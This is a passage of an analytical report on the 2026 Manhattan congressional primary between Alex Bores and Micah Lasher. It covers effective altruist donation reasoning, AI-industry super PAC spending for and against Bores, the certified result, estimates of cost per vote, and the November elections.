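Some readers had reason to be cautious because they had seen a similar campaign fail. In 2022, effective altruists gave money and time to Carrick Flynn's Oregon campaign, which centred on preventing pandemics. Flynn finished second of nine in the Democratic primary, despite heavy outside spending on his behalf.

A supporter's review on the EA Forum blamed Flynn's loss on his lack of local connections and political experience. He had only recently moved back to Oregon and had voted in just 2 of the previous 30 elections. Much of the outside money came from a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, and opponents portrayed Flynn as a tool of the cryptocurrency industry.

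The review also criticised some supporters for concluding that the race would be close because betting markets gave Flynn and the eventual winner, Andrea Salinas, about a 50% chance each. Odds can also be equal when one candidate will probably win by a large margin but nobody knows which one. Neyman avoided this mistake by estimating the chance of a narrow loss separately from the chance of a win.

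A local Democratic organiser replied that fewer than ten Oregonians outside Flynn's family had donated to his campaign, while Salinas had received more than 750 in-state contributions. The organiser thought effective altruists would have done more for pandemic preparedness by spending the money on outreach to Salinas.

Bores was a sitting legislator with local allies, so he did not have Flynn's main weaknesses. The organiser's advice is harder to dismiss, because it resembles the relationship-building that Neyman ranked just below Bores. Neyman also worried about how donors would react to another defeat. He reminded them that Bores was the underdog, and asked them to consider whether a loss would discourage them from supporting similar campaigns later.

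### The cost to a donor's career

Neyman warned about public donation records because he believed the Trump administration was illegally applying loyalty tests for some federal jobs. He guessed that it also held donations to Democrats against applicants. People who had recently given to Democrats already faced most of this risk. For most other people in AI safety, he thought a small donation of about $250 was not worth making, because it would do too little good to justify the risk.

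He offered a rule for donors with no such record who were considering the full $7,000. In it, *p* is the probability that the donor will want a federal job, and *r* is the good the donor would do in government as a fraction of the good from electing Bores. He said technical researchers should donate if *p* × *r* is below 2%, and governance researchers if it is below 1%.

The rule compares two amounts of good, both measured against a Bores victory:

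- **Benefit:** $7,000 adds 0.07 points to Bores's chances. Neyman roughly tripled this to 0.2 points, because someone willing to give to Bores would probably give to similar candidates later.
- **Cost:** he saw a 50% chance that a present or future administration would discriminate against donors, and a 20% chance that a donation would then cost a technical researcher the job. The expected loss is 10% × *p* × *r*.

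The two are equal when *p* × *r* is 2%. For governance researchers, he doubled the 20% to 40%, which halves the threshold.

Suppose a technical researcher has a 10% chance of wanting a federal job and would do 3% as much good there as Bores would in Congress. Multiplying the two gives 0.3%, far below the 2% threshold, so the researcher should donate. A governance researcher who would do the same amount of good in a federal job should hold back if the chance of wanting one is above one third.

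The tripling makes a large difference. For someone who plans to give only once, the thresholds fall to 0.7% and 0.35%. The technical researcher should still donate, but the governance researcher should now donate only if *p* is no higher than about 12%.

Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on Neyman's EA Forum post, thought effective altruists were far too worried that their donations would be held against them. "Nobody cares," he wrote, because people do not look up each other's donations. He argued that donors could easily defend a gift to one of the few politicians who took AI risk seriously, and that political memories are short, since JD Vance had once called Trump "America's Hitler" and still became vice president.

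A user named Dicentra called the first point "very false" for people who might enter government, and said it was irresponsible advice. People working in government had told Dicentra that the administration was checking applicants for past support of Democrats. Abramovitch then backed off by "maybe 20%", but still said that people overestimate their chances of moving into government, especially in the next three years.

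Dicentra was right about applicants for federal jobs. Vance is a poor comparison because a prominent politician can offer a president things that a junior applicant cannot. Abramovitch's later point is better, but Neyman's rule already accounts for it, since a person unlikely to seek a government job has a low *p*.

### Who gave

Employees of AI companies were among the donors. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026) analysed federal records up to the end of March 2026. Anthropic employees had made 302 donations to political campaigns, worth more than $880,000. Bores received the most, $186,000, followed by Wiener with more than $110,000. OpenAI employees had made 162 donations, worth more than $300,000. People at several AI safety and effective altruist organisations had also given to Bores and Wiener.

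Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later published figures for January 2025 to June 2026:

| Employer | Donors to Bores | Amount to Bores | Donors to Wiener | Amount to Wiener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 45 | $254,000 | 34 | About $200,000 |
| OpenAI | 16 | $86,000 | 17 | $93,000 |

The average donor to Bores at each company gave more than $5,000, so many must have donated for the general election as well as the primary. These figures cover only direct donations to the campaigns. Some of the same employees gave much larger sums to super PACs.

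None of this shows how much money Neyman's post raised. Transformer mentioned forum threads urging support for Bores and Wiener but did not measure their effect. Employees of AI companies follow AI policy closely and could have learned about Bores from the RAISE Act, from colleagues or from the industry's attacks on him. At least two commenters told Neyman they had given the maximum. The campaign could have counted the donations made through the special link in his post, but no total appears to be public.

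## What did the AI-industry super PACs do, and how did the race end?

As Neyman had expected, Leading the Future opposed Bores. It announced its campaign against him in November 2025 and eventually spent about $8 million. Other groups with money from the AI industry spent more than twice as much to support him.

### Leading the Future

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI, launched the network in August 2025 with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other investors. NOTUS, a Washington news site, lists Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity among the other main donors. The network has an affiliated super PAC for each party. Think Big, which works in Democratic races, ran the campaign against Bores.

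Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in federal filings. The larger total includes money raised by nonprofit advocacy groups, which may explain much of the difference.

Its stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, and the people who support those policies, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. It wants one national set of rules instead of different rules in each state. However, its co-leader Josh Vlasto denied that it opposed state laws as such. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), he pointed out that it supported the RAISE Act.

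The network supported the weakened version of the law that Governor Hochul signed. CNBC reported that it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger version. Hochul had not yet signed the law in November 2025, so the attacks at that point might have affected the negotiations. But more than two thirds of the money came after Neyman's April update, when the law was already final. By then, beating Bores could affect only what he did next and what other legislators dared to do.

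### The ads

An early ad warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Most later ads focused much more on Bores's work at Palantir and the company's contracts with ICE than on AI policy. That subject was better suited to Manhattan Democrats, but it was an odd choice because a Palantir co-founder was helping to fund the group behind the ads. Bores replied that he had quit Palantir over its ICE work.

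Bores also used the attacks to promote himself. When the network threatened to spend millions against him for wanting to regulate AI, he told journalists, "I just basically forward that to my constituents", as quoted in *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. Neyman had expected him to say little about AI during the campaign, because few voters cared about it. Instead, AI arguably became his main issue, and he got national news coverage that House candidates rarely receive.

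### Making an example of a likely loser

Neyman concluded in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* that Leading the Future was not really trying to lower Bores's chances. He reasoned that Bores was the underdog and would probably lose anyway, and that the network could take credit for the loss. Other politicians would see what had happened to Bores and avoid the subject of AI.

Neyman thought the network had copied this from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a California congresswoman running for the Senate, who finished third in the primary. Neyman believed that her defeat had scared Congress away from regulating cryptocurrency. Congress later passed a major bill that the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. But Fairshake spent about $200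 million on the 2024 elections, much of it to support friendly candidates, so it is hard to say how much the attack on Porter contributed.

Neyman also thought the attacks had helped Bores by bringing him favourable coverage. He had raised his estimate of Bores's chances from 20% to 30%, mostly through many small updates, and put Lasher at 55% and Schlossberg at 15%. He did not think the attacks were therefore proven to be a mistake, because if Leading the Future wanted to frighten other politicians, it could help Bores a little and still succeed as long as he lost.

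One commenter pointed out that the strategy works only if politicians and their advisers misjudge what the money did, and they have strong reasons to judge it correctly. The commenter suggested telling influential journalists that the attacks had helped Bores. Someone replied that being attacked in ads is unpleasant whether or not the ads lose the candidate any votes, and that this could deter some people by itself.

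### The money on Bores's side

Public First, the rival network, started a few months after Leading the Future and supports stronger AI safety rules. Brad Carson runs its nonprofit, Public First Action, which has ties to three super PACs. One of them, Jobs and Democracy PAC, supports Democrats and spent heavily on Bores.

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, gave Public First Action $20 million in early 2026 on the condition that the group not spend it on elections. A spokesman told CNBC that the money was for educating the public about AI policy. But Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot tell who paid for that transfer. Even if the group followed Anthropic's condition, the gift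 may have freed other donors' money for campaigning.

Some of the money is easier to trace. Public First's own super PAC raised about $3.4 million that quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, and passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged $3.5 million for Bores. He spent it through his own super PAC, You Can Push Back. Another super PAC, Dream NYC, supported Bores.

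This help gave his rivals a new line of attack. At a debate on 4 June, Lasher said Bores was telling voters "half the story" by complaining about one AI company's money while another company and a cryptocurrency billionaire supported him. Schlossberg called Bores's proposed regulation "a dream come true" for technology companies. Three of the five commercials in one break were about Bores, and in one of them Think Big, a super PAC funded by AI investors, called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests (Izaguirre, 2026, *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*).

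Lasher's charge had some basis, since people with a financial interest in Anthropic funded much of the support for Bores. But Bores had passed his AI bill before any of these groups spent money on him, so they can hardly have bought his position.

### How much each side spent

Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put the AI groups' spending at $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. Other published totals are lower, mainly because they leave some groups out. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that Leading the Future and Public First together spent $21.3 million on the race. Leading the Future's share was about $8.1 million, which leaves $13.2 million for Public First. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* also reported roughly $13 million. Larsen's pledge brings the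 total for Bores to nearly $17 million, and Dream NYC and smaller groups could account for the rest of the $19 million.

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) credited Public First with about $15 million instead. Adding Larsen's money brings that to $18.5 million, so the total of about $19 million is plausible with either figure.

These sums leave out Lasher's largest supporter, Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. Bloomberg had said he would spend $5 million on Lasher but ended up spending about $10 million. With his money included, outside groups spent around $18 million attacking Bores or promoting his main rival, and $19 million supporting Bores.

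### The result

Lasher won the primary on 23 June 2026 by 4,303 votes, or 4.0 percentage points. In the certified count, he received 41,940 of the 107,890 votes and Bores received 37,637. Schlossberg came third with about 11%.

| | Neyman's forecast, October 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | About 90,000 | 107,890 |
| Lasher's share | About 35% | 38.9% |
| Bores's share | 25% | 34.9% |
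| Bottcher's share | 15% | Left the race |
| Bores's margin of defeat | 1.6% chance of a loss by fewer than 1,000 votes | 4,303 votes |
| Leading the Future's spending | About $2 million if donations to Bores drew it in | About $8.1 million |

Neyman picked the right winner and was close on Lasher's share. Bores did ten points better than forecast, which was within Neyman's 13-point standard deviation. The race was also closer than Neyman had reason to expect. He gave Bores a 1.45% chance of losing by less than one point, which implies only about a 6% chance of losing by four points or less.

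Neyman's prediction about spending was his least accurate. Leading the Future spent about four times what he guessed, and his October estimate did not account for a rival network that spent even more on Bores's side.

### What it would have cost to close the gap

At Neyman's original price of $300 a vote, 4,303 votes would have cost about $1.3 million. At his April price of $700, they would have cost about $3 million. To raise the smaller sum, Bores would have needed about 370 more donors giving the $3,500 primary maximum. To raise the larger, he would have needed about 860.

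Both totals are probably too low. Neyman was estimating the cost of winning the next few votes, and that cost rises as a campaign runs out of people who are easy to persuade. Lasher's supporters and Leading the Future could also have responded to a sudden increase in Bores's spending by spending more themselves.

The $19 million in outside spending gives a rough check on the price per vote. Even if it had won Bores all 37,637 of his votes, each would have cost about $505. For the price to have been as low as $700, it would have had to win him about 27,000 votes, more than 70% of his total. If half of his voters would have supported him anyway, the average price was about $1,000, and closing the gap at that price would have cost $4.3 million.

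The true cost could be lower than this check implies, for two reasons. Shortly before an election, television stations must offer their lowest advertising rates to candidates but not to super PACs, so campaigns get more advertising per dollar. Also, a voter who switches from Lasher to Bores narrows the gap by two votes. But the true cost could also be higher, because the check uses an average cost per vote and the last votes usually cost more than that.

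### Why Bores lost

The simplest explanation for Lasher's win is local politics. He had worked for Nadler, who endorsed him, as did Hochul and Bloomberg. Nichols (2026), in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, added that many of the district's influential Democratic clubs backed him. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* described the result as a victory for the West Side, which Lasher represents in the Assembly, while Bores represents part of the East Side. Before Leading the Future spent anything on the race, Neyman already expected Lasher to finish ahead of Bores, so the attacks aren't needed to explain why he did.

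AI may not have mattered much to voters either. Rogelberg cited a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

Bores's allies argued that the attacks had backfired. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin also noticed that the network did not celebrate Bores's loss. When Axios asked about it, Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who favour a national framework for AI.

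The attacks probably helped Bores by giving him publicity and giving Public First and Larsen a reason to spend heavily on him. But Calvin's comparison exaggerates the effect, because a state legislator often starts a crowded race in single digits and gains support as voters learn who is running. A fairer comparison is with Neyman's forecast of 25% for Bores, made before the attacks began. Bores did ten points better than that, and Bottcher's withdrawal may explain some of the difference.

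If Leading the Future aimed to deter other politicians, the vote count matters less than how they interpreted the result. Before the primary, Bores had warned that the spending would discourage legislators from regulating AI. In his concession speech, he said that "the example set here tonight was very much not the one they intended", according to The Information, which called the result a Pyrrhic victory for the network. Carson called the result a "tactical defeat" for his own side.

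Lasher's win was also awkward for Leading the Future, which had spent $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress. Like Bores, Lasher supported the RAISE Act, which he had co-sponsored, and he also supports a moratorium on building data centres. On election night he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and pledged to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores. However, much of Neyman's case for Bores rested on his having made AI safety his first priority, which Lasher has not done.

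### The November elections

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and one had lost. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. Such records are easy to build by supporting candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

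The two networks put 42% of their primary spending into the fight over Bores. After the primaries, the AI groups mostly stayed out of close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general election was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The network finished the elections with just over $20 million left. Public First also had losses, since most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races lost. Scott Wiener, whom Public First also supported, won in San Francisco.

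These results should make politicians less afraid of the industry's money. White argued that cryptocurrency super PACs get much of their power in Congress from fear, and that their losses in the competitive races have greatly weakened that power. The same reasoning applies to AI groups, but it is a prediction about how politicians will react.

There is less evidence of what legislators have done. In April, Neyman's friends in Washington thought the threat was working. But Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and openly criticised AI super PACs. He then won his state senate primary on the same day that Bores lost. Members of Congress also kept drafting AI bills after Bores's primary, including the Senate draft in September.

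None of this shows how many legislators stayed quiet because of Bores's defeat. Carson told CNBC in July that more AI bills were appearing, but growing concern about powerful new models could explain the increase regardless of what the super PACs did. Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and the newly elected members will not vote on AI until 2027.
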